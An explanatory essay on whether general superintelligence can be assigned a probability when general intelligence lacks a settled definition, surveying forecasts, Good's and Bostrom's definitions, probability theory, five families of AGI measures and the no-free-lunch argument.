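# Can general superintelligence be given a probability while general intelligence has no settled definition?

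## What does it mean to give general superintelligence a probability?

General superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Forecasters publish probabilities that someone will build it, usually by a stated year, and use them to argue about how fast AI companies should go. But AI researchers disagree about what general intelligence is. In mathematics, a probability belongs to an exactly specified event, and a phrase that experts read in different ways may not specify one.

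The forecasts became much bolder in autumn 2026. In November the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that what it calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published that figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and urged the industry to pause or slow down. A week later the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, worried that some people were overreacting, but he too saw a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027. He also warned that in such forecasts generally, "different people are talking about different things."

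Other writers doubt that the target means anything definite. They usually object to the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human breadth and human level, but the same problem affects general superintelligence because it is also defined as "general". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, write that the term AGI "famously lacks a precise meaning". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think AGI is a flawed concept even in its most coherent form, partly because they doubt that humans are general. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Musser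 writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but has not yet met others.

The target can shift even within one forecast. Lifland and colleagues describe Top-Expert-Dominating AI in one place as AI that can automate all white-collar work, and in another as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Automating white-collar work does not necessarily require beating top experts, since a company can automate its payroll with software no better than an average clerk. "Virtually all tasks" might also include surgery and plumbing. Mowshowitz describes the same target as AI that can do all digital tasks, which is a third definition. The differences may hardly matter if, once a system meets one description, other systems soon meet the rest. But that is a further prediction about AI, and it cannot substitute for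 a definition.

### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

The British statistician Good (1965) described an early version of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

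The other standard wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats it. It tentatively defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom concedes that this is vague, as Wilks (2019) noted in a lecture critical of him. Particular words in the definition are vague in different ways.

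"Greatly", like Good's "far", is harder to apply in some domains than in others. Chess has a rating scale, so people can look up the gap between a program and the world champion and then argue about whether it is large. No one has a comparable scale for drafting a treaty or calming a frightened patient. At noughts and crosses, a program cannot surpass a person who already plays perfectly.

"Virtually all" permits exceptions without specifying how many or which. It also leaves open whether to count tasks, hours worked or wages paid, and the same machine could pass on one count and fail on another. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and his "all" includes that skill. Under "virtually all", a system could in principle qualify and still be a mediocre engineer. Bostrom evidently does not intend that, since he writes elsewhere that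 superintelligence would by definition be "much better at inventing than we are".

The phrase "domains of interest" doesn't specify whose interest counts or how to divide the domains. A weakness in geometry is a minor flaw if mathematics counts as one domain, but a failed domain if mathematics is divided into forty. The word "humans" also leaves open which humans are meant. Good compared his machine with the cleverest person. In another passage that Wilks quotes, Bostrom compares superintelligences with "the best current human minds", but over "many" domains rather than virtually all of them. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) sets a still higher bar, requiring a system more capable than large organizations of humans.

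A more careful definition is hard to write. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, they deliberately avoided "human-level intelligence" and asked about a machine able to do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought it might have been better to specify "most", and to say whether they meant most professions or the professions most working people do.

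The definitions are still useful, because a vague term can have clear cases at both ends. No machine built in the twentieth century was ultraintelligent on either a strict or a lax reading, so the event Good forecast plainly did not happen. (This doesn't show that his forecast was unreasonable, since things that are more probable than not often fail to happen.) The systems in between are hard to classify, and a forecast of when AI will *first* cross the line is about those systems.

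### Outcomes, events and axioms

Probability theory starts with a set of possible outcomes, usually written Ω. For one toss of a die, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), Ω is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. An event is a set of outcomes within Ω. "The die lands even" is the event {2, 4, 6}. A probability function P then gives each event a number, and in the elementary version of the theory that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933 it must obey three axioms:

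- P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
- P(Ω) = 1.
- P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B have no outcome in common.

If each face of a die has probability 1/6, the third axiom gives 3/6 for an even number. The axioms also imply that adding outcomes to an event never makes it less probable. If every outcome in A is also in B, then P(B) equals P(A) plus the probability of the outcomes in B that are not in A, and that probability cannot be negative.

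For superintelligence, an outcome is a complete way the world might go, and the event is the set of outcomes in which a superintelligent system exists by a certain date. "Before 2028" gives a smaller set than "before 2040", and "eventually" gives a larger set than either, so a probability quoted without a date doesn't refer to a definite event. The forecaster also needs a rule that determines whether each outcome belongs to the event, and "greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains" is not yet precise enough to be one.

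Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster has settled how to count cognitive tasks and is predicting the share of them at which the best AI will beat top experts at the end of 2030. She gives probability 0.5 to a share below 90 percent, 0.2 to a share from 90 up to 95, 0.2 to a share from 95 up to 99, and 0.1 to 99 or more. Her probability of superintelligence on this measure is 0.5 if "virtually all" tasks means at least 90 percent, 0.3 if it means at least 95 percent, and 0.1 if it means at least 99 percent. Two forecasters who publish 0.5 and 0.1 may therefore have the same expectations about AI and differ only in what they mean by "virtually all".

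Many published figures are also conditional. The probability of A given B is P(A ∩ B) divided by P(B), provided P(B) is above zero, which is the share of B's probability that falls on outcomes where A also happens. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents to assume that their human-level machine would exist at some point, and then to say how likely it was that a machine greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within 30 years. The median answer was 75 percent. Respondents who doubted that the human-level machine would ever exist had to set that doubt aside to answer, so the figure is not a 75 percent probability of superintelligence.

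### Frequency, chance and credence

The axioms of probability do not supply the starting probabilities. For example, they are consistent with a loaded die as well as a fair one. Where those probabilities come from depends on what we take a probability to measure. Philosophers have several accounts of this, and three matter here.

A frequency is a proportion in a series of cases, such as the share of a country's newborns last year who were girls. Insurers and epidemiologists rely on frequencies because they have many cases. The arrival of superintelligence would be the first event of its kind, so a forecaster has no past cases to count. She can use a broader class, such as all technologies that experts once expected within ten years, and count how many arrived within that time. But the proportion would depend on which class she chose.

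Chance is a physical tendency in the world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A radium atom, for example, has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. Some philosophers hold that one-off situations have chances too. On that view, the AI industry of late 2026 might have a physical tendency of a definite strength to produce superintelligence before 2030. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Gillies objects that no one can test statements about such single-case tendencies. David Lewis argued that if the world is deterministic, there are no chances between 0 and 1. Even if single-case chances exist, we have no way to determine this one, because nobody has a law of AI progress comparable to the law of radium decay, which physicists can check against a great many atoms.

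That leaves credence, a person's degree of belief in a statement, on a scale from 0 to 1. People can have credences about anything they can consider, including events without precedent, so credence is what a forecaster of superintelligence has to offer. Good was candid about this. He introduced his conclusions, the forecast among them, as primarily "the opinions of the writer", and earlier in the paper he had called the estimation of probabilities for events that have never occurred one of the main difficulties of his subject. (He had the retrieval of memories in mind there, but his own forecast is a fair example.)

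A probability produced by a formal model is still a credence, and it is only as good as the model's assumptions. Lifland and colleagues run simulations of AI progress. In August 2026, even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions put the probability that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November at less than 4 percent. In November they concluded from a report by the evaluation organization METR that AI was producing a speed-up of that size, and they rightly made sharp revisions to their forecasts.

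The probability axioms constrain credences somewhat. Anyone who gives 0.5 to superintelligence before 2028 must give at least 0.5 to superintelligence before 2030. But giving 0.001 for both dates is as consistent as giving 0.9 for both, so a reader can't choose between those estimates on consistency alone.

### An indefinite event and an ungrounded number

People who complain that the probability of superintelligence is "not well defined" can mean either of two things, and they often do not say which.

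Someone might say there is a 40 percent probability that Leeds will be a great city by 2040. When 2040 comes, two people could know every relevant fact about the city, including its wages, trains, orchestras and murder rate, and could still disagree about whether it is great. The event is indefinite because the statement doesn't specify which outcomes would make it true, so the person who gave the probability has not said what it is a probability of.

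The statement that Chile and Bolivia will sign a document titled the Treaty of Arica in 2090 is very definite, and a clerk could easily check it at the end of that year. But it is hard to say whether its probability today is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. There is no run of similar cases to count, no known chance, and hardly any evidence about either country's politics that far ahead. Any number is therefore ungrounded, meaning that a person can produce one and keep it consistent with their other credences without having much reason to prefer it to another ten times smaller.

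An event is indefinite if people who accept a complete record of everything that happens up to the date in question could still disagree about whether it occurred. If the record would settle the question, the event is definite, and the remaining issue is how good the forecaster's grounds are.

A forecast of superintelligence is open to both complaints, and both turned up in the comments under one blog post. The physicist Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, tried to work out what probability a sensible person could give to the "Singularity", the writer Vernor Vinge's name for a transformation of the world by machines that improve themselves. Nielsen split it into steps. A is human-level AI within a hundred years, B is rapid self-improvement that takes machines far beyond people, and C is the transformation. Since C needs B and B needs A,

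P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B).

He argued that a reasonable person would put each of the first two factors between 0.1 and 0.9 and the last between 0.2 and 0.9, because no one understands minds and machines well enough to justify a more extreme figure. Multiplying the three factors gives a probability between 0.2 percent and a little over 70 percent.

One commenter called the estimate silly because the event was indefinite. Nobody knows what intelligence is, he wrote, or has a measure of it that holds beyond the human range, so Nielsen might as well have estimated how many angels can dance on a pin. Another commenter, who worked on AGI himself, accepted the event but objected to the inputs. He suggested that the range might run from 0.0001 percent to 99 percent if Nielsen allowed properly for their uncertainty, though his own opinion was that the probability was "high" within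 twenty years. A third suggested adding a step between B and C. Nielsen replied, correctly, that the equation holds for any number of steps. The commenter answered that if Nielsen had split the last step in two and given each part the same range of 0.2 to 0.9, the range for that step would have become 0.04 to 0.81. Nielsen had chosen his ranges by judging how confident anyone could be about a step, so his result did depend on how many steps he named, which weakens the grounds for the number.

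Replacing "intelligence" with a list of tests and pass marks would answer the objection about angels, but it would give Nielsen no better reason to choose 0.2 over 0.02 for any of his factors.

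## What do people mean by general intelligence, and by exceeding it?

Researchers have tried to replace the word "intelligence" with something a person could check. Their definitions fall roughly into five families, based on paid work, the profile of human mental abilities, efficiency in learning, success across all possible environments, and performance against large organizations. Most of these researchers wanted to mark the point at which AI reaches human level. Defining superintelligence requires extending their scales upward, and some of the scales stop at the human level.

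### Paid work and skilled workers

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". To apply this definition, someone would have to list the kinds of work that employers pay for, give each a weight, such as its share of total wages, and add up the weights of the work that AI does better than people. The charter provides neither a list nor weights, and the weights would change over time. When a machine does a job for almost nothing, that job's share of total wages shrinks, and people move into work that the machine does badly. An AI could therefore take over most of the work that people were paid for in 2018 and still not meet the definition in 2030 if the weights were based on that year's wages.

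Paid work is also an odd proxy for intelligence. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price. It adds that legal or ethical reasons could keep a system from ever doing valuable work it is capable of. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that choosing economic value as the measure is itself a value judgment, because it treats other kinds of work as less important. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that a narrow product can earn billions of dollars, as the iPhone has, without being generally intelligent.

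An AI that outperforms people at all paid work has reached the top of the economic scale. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system close to the top "Replacement AI". It does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and more cheaply than people. (Surveys of AI researchers use similar thresholds.) Such a system could make every worker redundant while being only slightly better than each of them, whereas Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" suggests a wider margin.

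"Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, also considers performance across many tasks but does not use prices. It rates a system Competent at a task if the system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. For English writing, the comparison is with people who are literate and fluent in English. A system is Expert at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, Exceptional at the 99th, and Superhuman if it outperforms everyone. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, and physical tasks are optional. Artificial superintelligence is a general system at the Superhuman level.

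The scheme is useful for comparing definitions. Morris and colleagues put most older notions of AGI at the Competent level but OpenAI's at Exceptional, so two people who say "AGI" may mean levels as far apart as the 50th percentile and the 99th. But the scheme doesn't specify which tasks to include or how many of them a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100 percent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think it crude to sort systems into just "narrow" and "general", and propose five grades of generality instead.

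"Superhuman" in this scheme is a rank, so a program that is slightly better than the best human translator qualifies as fully as one that is far better. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, which tries to account for the size of the lead. At virtually all cognitive tasks, the AI must lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. Suppose that in chess the median professional has a rating of 2,500 and the champion 2,850. The champion leads by 350 points, so a superintelligent player needs a rating of at least 3,550. The rule is much harder to apply in domains that have no rating scale.

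### A profile of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues say an AGI has to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their measure from psychometrics, the design and analysis of mental tests, starting from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built this theory from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts a single general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

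Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each a tenth of the total score. They left out physical abilities on purpose. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one list of the theory's broad abilities has 16 entries, including smell, touch and bodily movement. The scores below are for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), and the maximum in each domain is 10.

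| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
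| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and don't invent facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Find the largest number in a list quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

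Anyone can grade by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so two careful graders may reach different totals. A score of 100 percent describes a person who has mastered everything in the table, which many people with degrees have not done.

The total depends on the weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 66 percent if the first three domains counted double, and 50 percent if the three memory domains did instead. The total can also hide a crippling weakness. They give the example of a system that scores 90 percent overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and would in effect have amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

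GPT-5's score of 57 percent is good evidence about that model but poor evidence about the AI of late 2026, because the published scores are now old. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still took its scores from the 2025 table. Earlier in 2026, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, running in software that lets it act as an agent, would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100 percent.

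Newer scores would not help with superintelligence, because the scale measures only up to the human level. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025. Since then, as Leibo and colleagues mention, AI runs have produced a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. A system that can do that gets 10 out of 10 in mathematics, the same as a system that can do school calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words, and give no tests for it, so their definition is as vague as his.

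Ordinary intelligence tests have the same limit. An IQ score gives a person's position in the human population, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If scores followed the bell curve even at the extremes, the highest among eight billion people would be about 195. An IQ of 400 is a figure of speech because it would not correspond to any position in that population.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a rival profile with a more careful human comparison, but it also stops at the top of the human range. They fault earlier tests, including those of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust human baselines. They want to give identical tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and calculate what percentage of the people each system outperforms.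 Their ten faculties include attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). The profiles they show so far are hypothetical, and the highest puts a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They warn that even a good sample won't capture the full scope of human ability. A sample of a thousand adults, for example, would probably contain no great mathematician, so a system could outperform all of them at mathematics without being superhuman.

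Some scales have no upper limit. The research organization Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index on which GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162. Scores can keep rising as long as someone writes harder tests. But these scores don't measure how either model compares with a person, so the index would need some human scores before anyone could use it to define superintelligence.

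### Efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. Chollet thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by skill itself, because a developer can raise a system's skill by supplying enough practice and data. If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, they have equal skill, but the first is far more intelligent on Chollet's definition.

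Chollet's ARC tests consist of small puzzles. In the earlier versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24 percent of the private set of the second version. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (The Aggregate Digest, 2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 85 percent on that version. The competition limited entrants' computing power, so the conditions were different, but AI plainly got much better at these puzzles.

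It's less clear that AI got much more efficient at learning. The percentage of puzzles solved measures skill, and a company can raise it by training a model on thousands of similar puzzles, which is one reason to keep making new kinds of test. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes them as testing how a system handles novelty and ambiguity, plans, and adapts.

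It is also hard to decide what counts as experience. A language model may pick up a new rule from three examples in a prompt, which looks very efficient, but it first trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. If that text counts as experience, the model is a slow learner. If it counts as knowledge the model had at the start, Chollet's definition still requires lowering the model's score to account for it. How much to lower the score is hard to settle, because nobody knows how much of the rule was already in the text.

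On this definition, a superintelligent system would need much less experience than the best human learners to reach the same skill in virtually all domains. This is impossible for some tasks. If the only example shows one red square turning blue, the rule might be that all red squares turn blue, or only those in the top row, and no learner can tell which without a second example. The room for improvement is in skills that take people years to learn. A system that became fluent in Mandarin after a week's worth of conversation would be a superhuman learner, but it might still speak worse Mandarin than a program trained on every Chinese book.

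### Reward across all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to people. Todd quotes their informal version from 2007, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is a single sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, which for this purpose is just a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
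- μ is an environment, a process that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some fixed reference computer.
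- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so simple environments count for most.
- Υ(π), the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

A toy example with three environments shows how the sum works. In each, the agent presses one of two buttons many times, and a perfect run earns a total reward of 1. The rewarded button is always the same in the first environment, alternates in the second, and follows a long repeating pattern with equal numbers of lefts and rights in the third. Suppose the shortest programs for the three environments are 2, 3 and 5 bits long (real ones would be longer). The weights are then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32.

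An agent called Sticker stays with the first button that gives a reward. It earns almost 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in each of the others. Another agent, Searcher, looks for elaborate patterns even where there are none, and earns 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

Υ(Sticker) = 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.5 + 1/32 × 0.5 = 0.328

Υ(Searcher) = 1/4 × 0.7 + 1/8 × 0.8 + 1/32 × 0.9 = 0.303

Sticker is more intelligent on this measure, although Searcher does better in two of the three environments and has a higher unweighted average, 0.80 against 0.67. The order also depends on the reference computer. If a different computer gave the alternating environment the 2-bit program and the constant one the 3-bit program, Sticker's score would fall to 0.266 and Searcher's would rise to 0.316. Leibo and colleagues accept that the choice of computer may matter in practice. Theorists often treat it as unimportant, because any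 general-purpose computer can simulate any other with a program of fixed length, but an extra 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

Unlike the psychometric total, this scale extends far above human scores and has a known upper limit, which is the score of Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. AIXI initially treats every computable environment as possible, gives simpler ones more probability, updates on what it observes, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. By construction, no agent can score higher. "Superintelligent" could therefore mean any score well above the human one, and Leibo and colleagues use the word this way, as an informal guide. They set no numerical thresholds and require only a significant difference between AGI and superintelligence.

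But nobody can calculate the score, for a person or a machine, because no program can compute K for every environment. There is also some doubt about what should count as the agent. Leibo and colleagues argue that the fair comparison with AIXI is a learning algorithm assessed over its whole lifetime, not a trained model. The weights are also strange for practical purposes. A program that simulates a tax office might be millions of bits long, so competence there adds almost nothing to an agent's score. Leibo and colleagues note that the sum could be restricted to tasks of "current and future human interest". That would make the score more relevant, but someone would again have to decide which tasks qualify.

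### Beating organizations

For practical purposes, Leibo and colleagues define AGI as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as one that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The experts get ten years to work on a single problem and may use only the technology of 2010. The AI should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten. A group of 20,000 experts would put 200,000 person-years into one problem.

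Limiting human experts to 2010 technology keeps the human side of the comparison fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, and experts with unlimited tools could in principle build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. Experts with 2010 technology could not do that within ten years. The AI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so the comparison is between two large organizations. For tasks where a group doesn't help, such as writing a poem, the AI is compared with the best individual.

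Leibo and colleagues also considered an alternative they call "human obsolescence", in which an AI is superintelligent if it does equally well with or without the help of a large group of people. They rejected it because the bar might be much higher, and because it wrongly suggests that people would no longer matter, when someone would still have to direct the AI toward results that people want.

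Of the five families, this one comes closest to what "greatly exceeds" suggests, since a group of 20,000 experts is far more capable than any individual. It is also the hardest to test. Nobody will actually isolate 20,000 experts for ten years with old laptops, so a judge would have to estimate what they would have achieved, and judges would disagree.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a more practical test, which compares an AI with groups of experts. It divides tasks into families and, for each family, divides the AI's average lead over the experts by the standard error, a measure of how far chance could have shifted that average. To pass, the AI needs a result of at least 2, or some other fixed threshold, in every family, and must also meet conditions on self-improvement, coordination and physical embodiment. The weakness is that the standard error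 shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so a long enough test can show that a tiny lead is real and let the AI reach the threshold. Suppose the AI leads by 0.01 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, and its lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 0.02 and the result is 0.5, well below 2. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.005 and the same lead gives a result of 2.

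### Two systems in different orders

People who disagree about general intelligence have different properties in mind, not just different ways of measuring the same property. Two imaginary systems show this.

Archive has trained on the records of most office professions and does their work better than experienced staff. It can't process sound and is bad at interpreting images. It has no memory from one day to the next, but makes up for this at work by rereading enormous files of notes. (Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions".) Thousands of copies of Archive working together can outdo a large research field on some problems. Archive is slow and clumsy at kinds of puzzles that aren't in its records.

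Apprentice has the mental abilities of a bright, well-educated adult in all ten psychometric domains and learns new rules quickly, but it has no professional training. Suppose testers get the following results, using the three button games in place of the full Legg–Hutter sum.

| Measure | Archive | Apprentice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total wages in jobs where it outperforms people | 60% | 5% |
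| Score on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues | 55% | 100% |
| Examples it needs to learn an unfamiliar rule | 200 | 3 |
| Legg–Hutter score on the three button games | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Share of problems on which it beats the ten-year group of experts | 30% | 0% |

Archive ranks above Apprentice on paid work and against organizations, but below it on the other three measures. If all five measured the same property, they would rank the two systems in the same order, just as feet and meters give different numbers for the heights of two towers but the same answer about which is taller. The thresholds conflict as well. Under OpenAI's charter, if "most" work means more than half of wages, only Archive is an AGI. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, only Apprentice is. Yet Archive, which fails their test for human-level intelligence, is closer than Apprentice to superintelligence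 as Leibo and colleagues define it.

After ten years of study, Apprentice might overtake Archive at paid work too. It would then be a different system from the one the testers examined, and a forecast for a given date depends on which version of Apprentice exists by then.

Whether real systems count as AGI also depends on the definition. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition, grouped slightly differently from the five here. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only for definitions based on task performance. It failed on the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions, and couldn't be judged on the economic ones without data on how far AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so others might judge some cases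 differently. But more test results would not remove the conflict, because people who accept every number in the table above can still disagree about which system is more intelligent. A labor ministry has good reason to care more about Archive, while someone who wants a machine that can handle unforeseen situations has good reason to prefer Apprentice.

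## Is general superintelligence a coherent thing to predict?

Some researchers think definitions of general intelligence conflict because there is no such thing to define. They hold that a system can be good at particular problems under particular conditions, and that the word "general" adds nothing. If they are right, "general superintelligence" does not describe an event that could be given a probability.

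This differs from saying that the event can't happen. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that a builder would have to model. A reader who accepts that argument should give AGI a probability of zero, which is still a well-defined probability.

### No learner is best on every problem

One argument against generality rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert and others began publishing in the 1990s. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) summarizes them as showing that all algorithms perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely.

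For example, a learner might see three binary digits and have to predict the fourth. A learner that expects patterns to continue predicts 0 after 000, which is right if the whole sequence is 0000 and wrong if it is 0001. A learner that always makes the opposite prediction is wrong about the first sequence and right about the second. The same thing happens after each of the eight possible openings, so each learner is right about 8 of the 16 possible sequences. Tossing a coin does equally well on average.

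Experience with other problems doesn't help. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) imagine an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit those three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0, although most people would guess 0. Learning from earlier problems which rules to expect is also a learning problem, so the same theorem applies to it. Even evolution needs some initial bias. If a population begins as a uniform sample of all possible rules, and only creatures with the right answer survive each day, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

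If "virtually all cognitive domains" meant a uniform average over all possible problems, machines, people and pigeons would all perform equally well. General superintelligence would then be well defined, but its probability would be zero. Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorems in roughly this way to reject as infeasible any definition of AGI that covers literally everything computable.

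But hardly anyone who forecasts superintelligence has that average in mind, because it consists mostly of problems that are close to random noise. Of all the possible sequences of 100 binary digits, fewer than one in a million have a description shorter than 80 digits. The rest have almost no pattern to find. Translating a contract and spotting a tumor on a scan do involve patterns, and *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) answers that intelligence is fitted to problems from worlds with regularities. Igel and Toussaint give a more exact condition in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. For a finite set of equally likely problems, the theorem holds only if shuffling the values in any problem always produces another problem in the set. A collection of real elevation maps fails this condition, because shuffling the heights on a map of Wales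 doesn't produce a map of a real place. Igel and Toussaint think that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it either.

Wolpert warns against taking too much comfort from this. An algorithm does well only if it suits the problems that actually come up, and knowing only that some problems are more likely than others isn't enough to identify that algorithm. Without some assumption about the landscape, nobody can prove that walking downhill is a better way to find a low point than walking uphill.

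He is right about what anyone can prove in advance, but once a machine exists, people can test it by giving it contracts and scans and counting its mistakes. Whether it will do as well on next year's contracts is a version of David Hume's problem of induction, which applies equally to bridges and aspirin. That problem limits a forecaster's grounds for assigning a probability, but it does not make the event ill-defined.

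### Majumdar's four missing pieces

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds this dependence on the problem set into the meaning of the term. On his account, nobody can say simply that a system A is an AGI. The full statement is AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), which has four more parts:

- T is the task family, the set of tasks that count.
- μ is the task distribution, which says how likely each task is to come up.
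- Π is the performance measure.
- B is the resource budget, which limits computing power, memory, practice, time and the use of tools.

Relative to these four, an AGI has to satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires it to reach a set score on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ, so δ is the highest failure rate allowed. Other axioms require, for example, that it benefit from earlier tasks or judge its own chances of success accurately. Majumdar says that strong claims about AGI that leave out the formal details are "undefined" rather than false, and he calls AGI timelines "category errors".

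His result about cliff sets is meant to show how fragile the label is. A cliff set is a group of tasks that the system fails and that a small change in the task distribution can make more common. One such change is to pick any task the system fails, draw it with probability η, and otherwise draw tasks as before. No set of tasks changes in probability by more than η, so the new distribution is close to the old one when η is small. But the system now fails with probability at least η. If η is greater than δ, the system no longer satisfies the breadth axiom and no longer counts as an AGI.

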